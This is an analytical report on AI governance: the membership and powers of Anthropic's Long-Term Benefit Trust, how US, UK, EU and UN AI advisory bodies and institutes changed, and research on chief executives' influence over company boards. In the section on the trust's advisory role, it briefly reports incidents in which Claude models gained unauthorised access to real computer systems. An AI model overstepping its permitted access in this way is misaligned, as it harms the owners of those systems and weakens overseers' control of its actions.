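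Stubbs has a weaker connection with the company. He was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude. Harvard announced he was leaving that role less than three weeks before he joined the trust, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. His old role made him a customer of Anthropic, which gave him some reason to be demanding. But if the committee has a say in what Harvard buys, he should probably stay out of decisions about Claude.

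### Has the trust lost its expertise in AI safety?

Critics say that the trust has moved away from AI safety towards general governance and national security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes mainly about AI, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The list of trustees partly supports them. Christiano, the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five, left within the trust's first year, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him. Matheny knew a good deal about AI policy, but his main field was national security, so the trust had security expertise from the beginning. The other three ran health charities or, in Robinson's case, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. The later appointments mostly replaced charity leaders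 with people from government and universities.

In its November 2026 prospectus, Anthropic still promises "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise", the same four fields it listed in 2023 when describing the trustees' backgrounds. Fontaine clearly covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs comes closest to covering AI safety. He uses AI in his research every day and has written about whether scientists can reproduce AI-assisted results when models give different answers to the same question. That knowledge is useful, but it is quite different from research on whether a model will deceive the people testing it.

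It is harder to show that the change of trustees altered what the trust does. Christiano left before the trust chose Kreps, its first director, so there are no earlier board appointments to compare with the later ones. The best available comparison is between two groups of three trustees. Shah, Bahl and Robinson chose Kreps and Hastings, both technology executives. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar chose Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and probably Liddell, who had led the stock market listing of General Motors. All four were experienced executives and none was an AI safety researcher. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that at least one of the trust's directors showed no visible concern about existential risk, which could apply to either group's choices. The appointments give no sign of membership drift, though four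 is a very small sample. The trustees' advice may also have changed after Christiano left, but they do not publish it.

Anthropic defends the trustees' range of backgrounds by arguing that advanced AI will affect far more than technology. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic mentioned global health, international security and the working of democratic institutions. Shah said that Cuéllar would help the company as AI became a factor in competition between states, and Daniela Amodei said that Bernanke would improve its understanding of how AI affects workers and economies. She praised Stubbs for following the evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field.

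These are sensible reasons, especially for a body whose main job is to choose directors. Judging whether someone will stand up to a chief executive takes experience of institutions, and Bernanke and Shah have plenty. The argument is weaker for the trust's other job, advising Anthropic on critical decisions about the risks of AI. On 30 July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Trustees who don't understand how Anthropic trains and tests models have to rely on its explanation of whether it has fixed the cause. Appointing an alignment researcher to the empty fifth seat would preserve the trust's breadth.

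The board has a similar gap. Before the listing, Anthropic set up a safety and risk committee of directors, which partly provides the board-level oversight that Stelling and colleagues had found to be weak at the company in 2025. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the trust, and Narasimhan has long experience of a heavily regulated industry in which a dangerous product can kill people. But neither has worked as an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two people who have, Kolter and Christiano. Anthropic's committee also has only two members, so it can act only when both agree.

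### What the listing changed

Anthropic (2026) set the price of its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin the next day. The sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that it covered 1.127 billion shares, which comes to about $93.5 billion. Buyers received very little control in return, because the company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
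|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
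| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a right to part of the company's profits or value. The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep that control. Each founder has promised to give away 80%.

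The listing left the trust's four board seats unchanged but changed who controls the other three. In 2023, Anthropic had created a seat for its investors so that the board would always hear their point of view. After the listing, the founders' share lets them decide the election of every director the trust does not choose, so outside investors cannot elect any directors.

This removes one danger to the trust, because shareholders who want faster growth cannot campaign to fill the remaining seats with directors who will press for it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave another example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for the site, their duty to shareholders would still have obliged them to accept his very high offer, whereas a public benefit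 corporation can consider more than the price.

But the listing also strengthened the founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the trust is supposed to check. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have given him permanent authority to vote their shares. A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share's votes, which gives some protection against any one founder. If they cannot agree, those votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's votes matter most when the founders are split.

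Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules classify Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on its nominating and governance committee. The trust exists to make the board more independent of management, yet its power allows a senior manager to help choose board candidates. The trust does not have to accept the committee's suggestions for its own four seats, and Hastings, one of its appointees, is the lead independent director.

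The founders' control ends when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. On a board of seven split into groups of two, two and three, a hostile shareholder who won every contested seat would need at least two annual elections to gain a majority. Large American companies have mostly given up such staggered boards, partly because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands and evidently sees this as an advantage. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power should grow when the founders leave.

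### Who can override the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic made it possible to change or abolish the trust. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to do this. First, the trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board, which they did in November 2024. The cut-off makes sense, because after that the trustees could have chosen the directors whose consent they needed. Third, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority was to rise as the trust's power grew.

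The third route has attracted the most criticism. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Neither the company's announcement nor the article by its lawyers said how large a majority was required. A low threshold might have let a few large investors abolish the trust whenever it got in their way, while a very high one would have made the power little more than a last resort.

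By 2026 the critics had more information, and loops found no clause in the September charter that let shareholders override the trust. Shareholders could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and the votes of a large majority of several classes of shares. Any power to act without the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October as an exhibit to its stock market filing.

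Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though his summary does not give the percentage required. Who holds this power matters at least as much as the percentage. In 2024 the obvious worry was that investors such as Amazon and Google would remove a trust that cost them money. Those companies now hold mostly non-voting shares, and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The founders are now best placed to override the trust, but they need the employees' support.

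That need may be a real restraint. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern about safety, and they might refuse to abolish a trust that was trying to enforce it. Employees who join a rival lose their voting shares, so the vote stays with people who still work at Anthropic. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees hold a large financial stake in the company and hear far more from the founders than from the trustees. In a similar dispute they might well take the founders' side, and they could vote formally as well as threaten to leave.

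### Independence, secrecy and the case for flexibility

loops raised a further doubt about the trust's independence. The September charter mentions a Voting Agreement, apparently signed by the trust, which Anthropic had not published. It might have obliged the trust to choose certain directors. Rijo's description of the October exhibits includes an agreement among stockholders but nothing called a voting agreement, though the one may have replaced the other.

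Until those exhibits appeared, outsiders had to judge the trust largely from Anthropic's announcements and charter, and even careful reporters could not be sure what the trustees were allowed to do. Four days before the exhibits appeared, the Wall Street Journal's Theo Francis still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Francis also wrote that the trust could block important decisions, while the company's 2023 announcement mentioned only a right to advance notice of them.

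Publishing the agreement answered much of that criticism, but it came three years late, when Anthropic needed to satisfy investors, and it did not make the trustees' work more visible. Their main public statement of 2026 is a commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. The DeepMind Health reviewers had far less formal power, yet they published critical annual reports. Anthropic's trustees could do the same under their existing powers. If they reported each year how they chose directors, what information they asked for and whether the company refused any of it, outsiders could compare the trust's work before and after a change of members.

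Trustees can give blunter advice in secret, and executives may show them unfinished work that they would never show to a body that publishes everything. Axon's engineers talked openly to its ethics board for that reason. This is a reason to keep particular conversations confidential, but it does not explain why the rules for overriding the trust should have stayed secret until October 2026.

Anthropic made the trust easy to change because it was an experiment. In 2023 the company wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", and that it was not yet offering the trust as a model for others. It wanted a structure that could survive attempts to get round it but that people could repair if it turned out badly. A self-selecting body with no way to correct it could spend years choosing members who cared less and less about its original purpose.

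Altman's return to OpenAI, which employees and Microsoft forced on the directors, supports part of this argument. A formal procedure for overruling the trustees at least sets out who must agree and how many of them, which is better than settling the dispute through threats over a weekend. But the trustees are most likely to need their powers in a serious dispute with Anthropic's founders, who now hold most of the votes that shareholders can cast. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees have never publicly opposed the founders on such a question, so nobody knows whether the employees would let the founders overrule the trustees.

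## Government AI boards and institutes after a change of government or policy

Governments create most of their AI bodies by executive decision, and a later minister or president can close such a body without asking the legislature. A few bodies rest on a law, which binds the government until the legislature changes it. But even a law that requires a committee to exist may leave a minister free to choose its members, dismiss them or appoint nobody. Six American and British bodies changed as follows between 2023 and 2026:

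| Body | Basis | Members or leaders | Mandate | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security AI board (US) | Executive order | All dismissed in January 2025 | Abolished in March 2025 | Stopped |
| National AI Advisory Committee (US) | Act of Congress | No published list in July 2026 | Same in law | No meetings scheduled in July 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute (US) | Executive decision | Repeated changes of director | Changed in June 2025 | Testing continued, publication stopped |
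| AI Council (UK) | Executive decision | All left in 2023 | Ended | Stopped |
| Advisory board, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | Executive decision | All left in 2023 | Ended | The centre's staff carried on |
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | Executive decision | Chair stayed | Narrowed in February 2025 | Continued |

### The Homeland Security board

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a board to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) allowed the Secretary to appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms, renewable twice. The Secretary chaired the board but had no vote. The Secretary had to ignore political affiliation when choosing members but could dismiss any of them without giving a reason.

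The board could only give advice, mainly on how operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airlines, should use AI. Because the subject was sensitive, the Secretary exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that lets the public follow the work of most such committees.

Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, started his AI board with 22 members, Biometric Update reported. Ten of them ran technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Adobe, Nvidia, AMD and Cisco. The first seven of these companies developed AI models. The heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence company Northrop Grumman brought the number of large-company chief executives to 13. The remaining members included the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, academics and leaders of civil rights groups.

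Some experts objected to the conflicts of interest, according to Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*. Their objection was reasonable, because the board was going to advise infrastructure operators on products that several members sold. An AI company would prefer guidance that makes the operator, rather than the developer, responsible for checking a system. The members also sat as representatives of outside interests, not as temporary government employees, so the conflict-of-interest laws for federal employees did not apply to them.

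The best defence of choosing chief executives is that their companies would have to carry out much of the board's advice, and they could commit the companies to it. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board's help, that divided responsibility for safety among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. It gave developers duties, so the executives had not simply passed the burden to their customers. But the framework was not binding, so it was easy to support.

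Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. The same day, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In a letter seen by Reuters, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". That month Trump also revoked Biden's executive order, which removed the board's original basis.

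The board then existed without members for more than six weeks. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished it from 7 March, together with seven other bodies. The department cited the Homeland Security Act, under which the Secretary had created the board, and, oddly, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which it had exempted the board. The members and the charter were both gone within seven weeks, so nobody can say how a board chosen by Trump would have used the same mandate.

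### What a law protects

Huffman's order also covered committees that Congress had created. In a 2025 letter of protest, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, listed many of the affected committees and the legal basis of each. Congress had created more than half of those he listed, including committees on aviation security and on navigation in the Great Lakes. None of these congressionally created committees was among the eight bodies that the department abolished in March. The law had preserved the committees, but it had not protected their members from dismissal. The Trump administration likewise dismissed members of the National Science Board, which dates from 1950, according to CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*.

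The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has the same kind of protection. Congress created it in a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, near the end of Trump's first term. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee. The members must advise the president on many subjects, including American competitiveness, the effects of AI on workers, and whether the government is dealing adequately with ethical and safety issues. A subcommittee must advise on police use of AI, including bias in face recognition. Most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them, but Congress exempted this one.

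Congress was much less exact about membership. The Secretary of Commerce must draw on a broad range of expertise, including from companies, universities and civil rights groups, and consider recommendations from Congress and others. But the law sets no number of members, length of term or grounds for removal. The Department of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in 2022, for three-year terms, and added four later. Most terms were therefore due to end in 2025, within months of Trump's return, so his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could replace nearly the whole committee without dismissing anyone.

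On 28 January 2025 the old members approved a draft report advising the new president on ten subjects, according to MeriTalk. *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) quotes a person familiar with the report, who said the committee's priorities "remain focused on competitiveness, workforce, AI literacy, AI education". The ten subjects also included standards, governance and law enforcement. Biden's Commerce Secretary had chosen these members, but the list could have been written under either president, perhaps because Congress had already fixed most of the agenda.

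Since then the committee has existed mainly in name. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* shows that the department closed 14 discretionary committees in February 2025 but still lists NAIAC as active. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which supports the committee, asked for nominations that April. In September, the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from Congress's auditors, listed NAIAC among ten groups with a role in federal AI oversight. But in July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings, and the members' names were available only by email request.

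The committee's formal mandate is the same as in 2021, except that NIST now says members may also be asked about topics in Trump's AI Action Plan. In practice, the mandate appears to have shrunk almost to nothing. This does not necessarily break the law, which requires a report only once every three years. If the early 2025 report counts, the next is not due until 2028. A government that dislikes such a committee therefore does not need to abolish it.

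### The American institute loses its name and its directors

The US AI Safety Institute was an office within NIST that the Biden administration set up to test advanced AI models, with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that made them. It had a director and staff but no outside members. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. No law required the institute to exist, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change its task himself.

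In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate its safety and vulnerabilities. Although the institute's tests were voluntary, Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk.

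Testing continued under the new name. In March 2026 NIST (2026) described automated evaluations of models' abilities in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. The centre was also coordinating tests for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, subjects that many people worried about catastrophic risks would have chosen too. Its technical work therefore changed less than the new name suggested, at least in the first nine months.

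The government, by contrast, altered the charter of the institute's consortium of outside organisations but kept its members. The consortium started in 2024 with about 200 companies, universities and other groups, and grew to about 280. In 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name and revised its scope, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST planned to ask them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The six new working groups still covered risks, bias, and chemical and biological security. However, NIST had published so little about the consortium's earlier work that outsiders have almost nothing to compare with the new programme.

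In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director, but changed its mind while he was still completing the formalities. It appointed Chris Fall instead, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director, and ANSI (2026) reported in September that he was still running both organisations.

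The centre also got a third name. According to the Department of Commerce, Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial systems. That is close to its role under the second name, so only the name seems to have changed.

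A change in who directs the staff may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time the department chose Burns and then Fall.

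In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two former government officials as saying that the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published reports on the safety of AI systems.

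Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needed money, since its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, whose models the centre would test, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more support. But White House attention helps the public only if the centre can still report unfavourable findings, and by November it was not reporting anything publicly.

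The turnover of directors alone does not explain why the centre stopped publishing. Within the same few months, staff had left, the White House had become involved, and the centre had little money. A permanent director with a secure position might have insisted on publication, whereas an acting director who also runs a much larger agency has less time to argue for it. To show that having an acting director made the difference, researchers would need to know who decided to stop publishing and when.

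Congress could give the centre a firmer legal basis. A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write a Center for AI Security and Innovation into law. NAIAC's experience suggests that such a law would keep the centre open but do little to safeguard its findings unless it also protected the director or required the centre to publish them.

### Britain's quieter changes

Britain closed two expert groups without a change of government. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts led by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, had advised ministers since 2019. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 called for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, had its own board of outside advisers. In 2018 ministers planned to establish the centre in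 law, but they never did.

Both groups ended in 2023, under the same Conservative Party that had created them. Ministers had shifted their attention from data ethics and the general growth of AI to dangerous capabilities, and they changed their advisers to match. The government was preparing to host the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park that November, and had formed a taskforce to study the most advanced models. The taskforce's advisers included Paul Christiano, then also a trustee at Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

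Some of the old advisers' work continued. The civil servants at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation carried on without the board, and in February 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Its mandate was broadly the same, but no group of outsiders had a standing right to comment on it any longer. This kind of change is harder to notice than a mass dismissal, because an official unit with much the same staff continues to publish guidance.

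The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025, seven months after the Labour Party won a general election, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI being used to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed, stayed on and endorsed the new name.

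The British institute's mandate narrowed while its leadership stayed the same, nearly the reverse of what later happened in the United States. The institute continued to test models and publish research, including a December 2025 report on trends in the abilities of the most advanced systems. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other in 2025, but only the American body is known to have gone silent, so the name is a poor guide to what happened. Stable leadership may have helped the British institute, and its budget, about eight times that of the American body, surely did.

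### Two panels with written membership rules

The European Union and the United Nations have tried to set more of the membership rules in advance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel of independent experts, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for it in March 2025. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission chooses them for their scientific or technical expertise and must ensure a fair balance of gender and geography.

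Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose AI models. This rule would have excluded at least seven of the executives on the Homeland Security board. Members must also publicly declare their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The rules protect members from the industry better than from the Commission, which selects them and can decline to renew their terms after two years.

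Besides giving opinions, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it suspects that such a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model. It can also do nothing, so the alert is less powerful than the right of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release. The Commission could enforce the rules on these models only from August 2026, which left little time for an alert to lead to a penalty by the end of that year.

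The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, so neither can fill the panel alone. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot join. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. This rule is milder than the EU's, which requires independence from AI companies.

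The Assembly appointed the first 40 members of the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American government could not stop these appointments, although an American president could quickly dismiss the Homeland Security board. In return for that security, the panel has a modest task. It reviews existing research and reports once a year, without recommending particular policies or covering military uses of AI. It has no power to demand a model from a company or to test one. Its first report was due in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

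The UN panel shares a weakness with NAIAC. Its members all started together, so their terms all end in 2029, and the Assembly could then replace everyone at once. The EU panel will have the same weakness if the Commission appoints its members in a single group.

### Should a new government choose its own advisers?

Voters elect a government partly to change policy, and advisers whom its opponents chose may not want to help. Even Peters, who called the Homeland Security dismissals "brash and shortsighted", accepted that "every President has the right to their own advisors". Advice is also of little use to a minister who distrusts the people giving it. If Trump had kept the Homeland Security board, nothing would have obliged his Secretary to read what its members wrote. Company chief executives also held most of the board's seats, so a new government had little duty to preserve it for its independence.

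The first argument for continuity is that dismissals interrupt work. Peters complained that Huffman had removed the members before any replacements were ready. One of the boards was investigating Salt Typhoon, a major intrusion into American telecommunications networks, when it lost its members. New advisers could have taken over such an inquiry if the department had appointed them in time. Peters was therefore objecting mostly to the gap in membership, which a president could have avoided without giving up any control.

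*DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), an essay by a former member of one of the department's committees, predicts that the dismissals are "guaranteed to produce committees that will tell DHS" what Trump wants to hear, and calls them a complete break with past practice. The prediction is too strong, though advisers who have just seen a whole group dismissed have an obvious reason to be careful. The claim of a complete break is only partly right. Under Biden, Mayorkas had dismissed the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and then rebuilt it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary makes structural changes to the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC)*. The 2025 dismissals were new in their scale, since Huffman emptied every committee on one day.

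Whether a new government should replace a body's members depends largely on what the body does. A new government can reasonably want different advisers on political questions, such as how much risk a country should accept in return for faster innovation. But the answer to a factual question, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, should be the same whoever won the last election. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. A new administration may change those standards, but it would serve drivers badly if it also hid the crash results.

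On this view, closing the Homeland Security board was a fairly ordinary use of political power, even if it was carelessly done, while the silence of the American testing centre is more serious. The division is not always clear, because somebody has to decide which facts are worth testing. When Kyle took bias off the British institute's agenda, he made a political choice about what the public would learn. But he made it openly, and the institute kept publishing its findings on the risks still on its agenda.

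## What research on company boards and audit committees has found

A company's board usually changes one vacancy at a time, often with the chief executive helping to fill it, whereas a new president can dismiss a whole advisory board in a day. Listed American companies publish their directors' names, the dates they joined and the accounts they oversaw, so economists have compared thousands of boards, measuring dismissals, pay, spending and the quality of accounts. An AI company's chief executive may gain influence over its directors in much the same way as at other companies, although those directors also have other things to oversee.

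### How a successful chief executive gains a friendlier board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, use a bargaining model to explain how directors can still supervise a chief executive who helped to choose them. In the model, nobody knows exactly how able the chief executive is at first, and the directors revise their estimate after seeing the company's results. If they now expect a replacement to do better, they dismiss the chief executive. If not, the chief executive stays and negotiates with them, openly or tacitly, over who will fill the vacant seats.

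In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the chief executive wants new directors who will not examine his work too closely, because what they find might lead to his dismissal. The existing directors have a reason to want vigilant colleagues, who would help them notice early if he was no longer the right person for the job. The better his past results, the stronger his position, because he looks better compared with anyone the company could hire instead.

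Suppose the directors expect an average replacement to earn the company $100 million a year, and after several good years they expect the current chief executive to earn it $130 million. Losing him would cost the company $30 million a year, so he can ask for concessions worth up to that amount, some as pay and some as a board seat for someone he likes. If poor results lower the estimate to $105 million, he has little bargaining power, and the directors can insist on an independent new director. If the estimate falls to $95 million, they replace him.

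A long run of good results therefore tends to produce a less independent board, without anyone breaking a rule. Each friendly newcomer also joins the group that will negotiate with the chief executive over the next vacancy. A less independent board may do no harm while he performs well, but it becomes dangerous if his judgement later gets worse or the company's circumstances change, because the directors may be less likely to notice.

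The model also makes the evidence on boards harder to interpret. If success gives a chief executive a friendlier board, profitable companies will often have weak boards, even if weak boards do nothing for profits. A simple comparison of strong and weak boards cannot separate the effect of the board from that of the success that shaped it.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits the bargaining model fairly well, since Sam Altman had a very large advantage over any successor and returned to a board with new members. But the model attributes a chief executive's bargaining power to the directors' own opinion of the executive's ability, and much of Altman's came from the staff's loyalty and Microsoft's job offer.

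### When the chief executive helps to choose

Many boards leave the search for new directors to a nominating committee. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied what happened when the chief executive sat on that committee or the company had none. Both arrangements used to be common. Klein (2000), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, found one or the other in just over 52% of her sample of large American companies from the early 1990s.

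When the chief executive was involved in choosing directors, companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" directors, who do not work for the company but have another tie to it, such as a business relationship. In an earlier version of the study, Shivdasani and Yermack also reported that the independent directors these companies appointed were more likely to sit on many other boards, which presumably left them less time for this one. Share prices also reacted less favourably when these companies appointed an independent director, perhaps because investors doubted that someone the chief executive had helped to pick would be independent in practice. But companies that let the chief executive choose directors probably differ from other companies in many ways, and investors may have been reacting to one of those differences.

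Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, sits on the company's nominating committee. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a check this committee has on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that position, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse its approval and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the board's seven seats without the agreement of the committee or the employees.

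This influence is milder than the kind Shivdasani and Yermack studied, because the employees make the final decision and the rule covers only one seat. But that seat makes the difference between a majority and a minority of the board.

### Counting co-opted directors

A chief executive can influence appointments without sitting on any committee, so Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked for a measure that would pick up informal influence too. They counted the directors who had joined after the chief executive took office and divided by the size of the board:

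co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. On a board of ten with six such directors, it is 0.6. Researchers measured it at companies in the S&P 1500, a group of large, medium-sized and small listed American companies, from 1996 to 2010. The average across about 18,000 yearly observations was 0.47, so a board at 0.6 was somewhat more co-opted than usual.

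They also tried a version of the measure that weights directors by their years of service, on the theory that long-serving directors have more influence. Suppose the six co-opted directors have each served three years and the other four have each served ten. The co-opted directors then account for 18 of the board's 58 years of service, or 0.31, about half the simple figure of 0.6. The two versions led to similar results.

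Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They also controlled for factors such as company size, the chief executive's tenure and the share of independent directors. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option (0.32), which would take an average board from 0.47 to 0.79.

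| Outcome | Change with 0.32 more co-option | Result of the 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and early departure | Weaker by almost two thirds | Same direction, less certain |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 7% higher, about $345,000 | Same direction, clear |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but possibly chance | No clear effect |
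| Capital spending as a share of assets | 3% higher | No clear effect |

On an average board, poor company returns made the chief executive considerably more likely to leave, while on a fully co-opted board they made almost no difference. Because companies often describe a dismissal as voluntary, the researchers counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, so the count probably includes some who left for better jobs. The result concerns how much departures depended on returns, not how many there were. In the same analysis, early departures were more common on highly co-opted boards, perhaps partly because a board is usually most co-opted near the end of a chief executive's time in office.

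The effect on pay is more modest, as the board at 0.6 would pay its chief executive roughly 3% more than an average board. The result on capital spending is weaker, because it disappeared when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time. Coles and colleagues could not tell whether the extra spending hurt shareholders, although they cite separate work in which the quality of acquisitions fell as chief executives gained control of their boards.

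These patterns could still arise from the bargaining that Hermalin and Weisbach describe, in which successful chief executives win both higher pay and friendlier boards. The last column of the table is an attempt to rule this out. In 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that independent directors make up a majority of every listed company's board. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. Co-option therefore rose for a reason that had little to do with the chief executive's performance.

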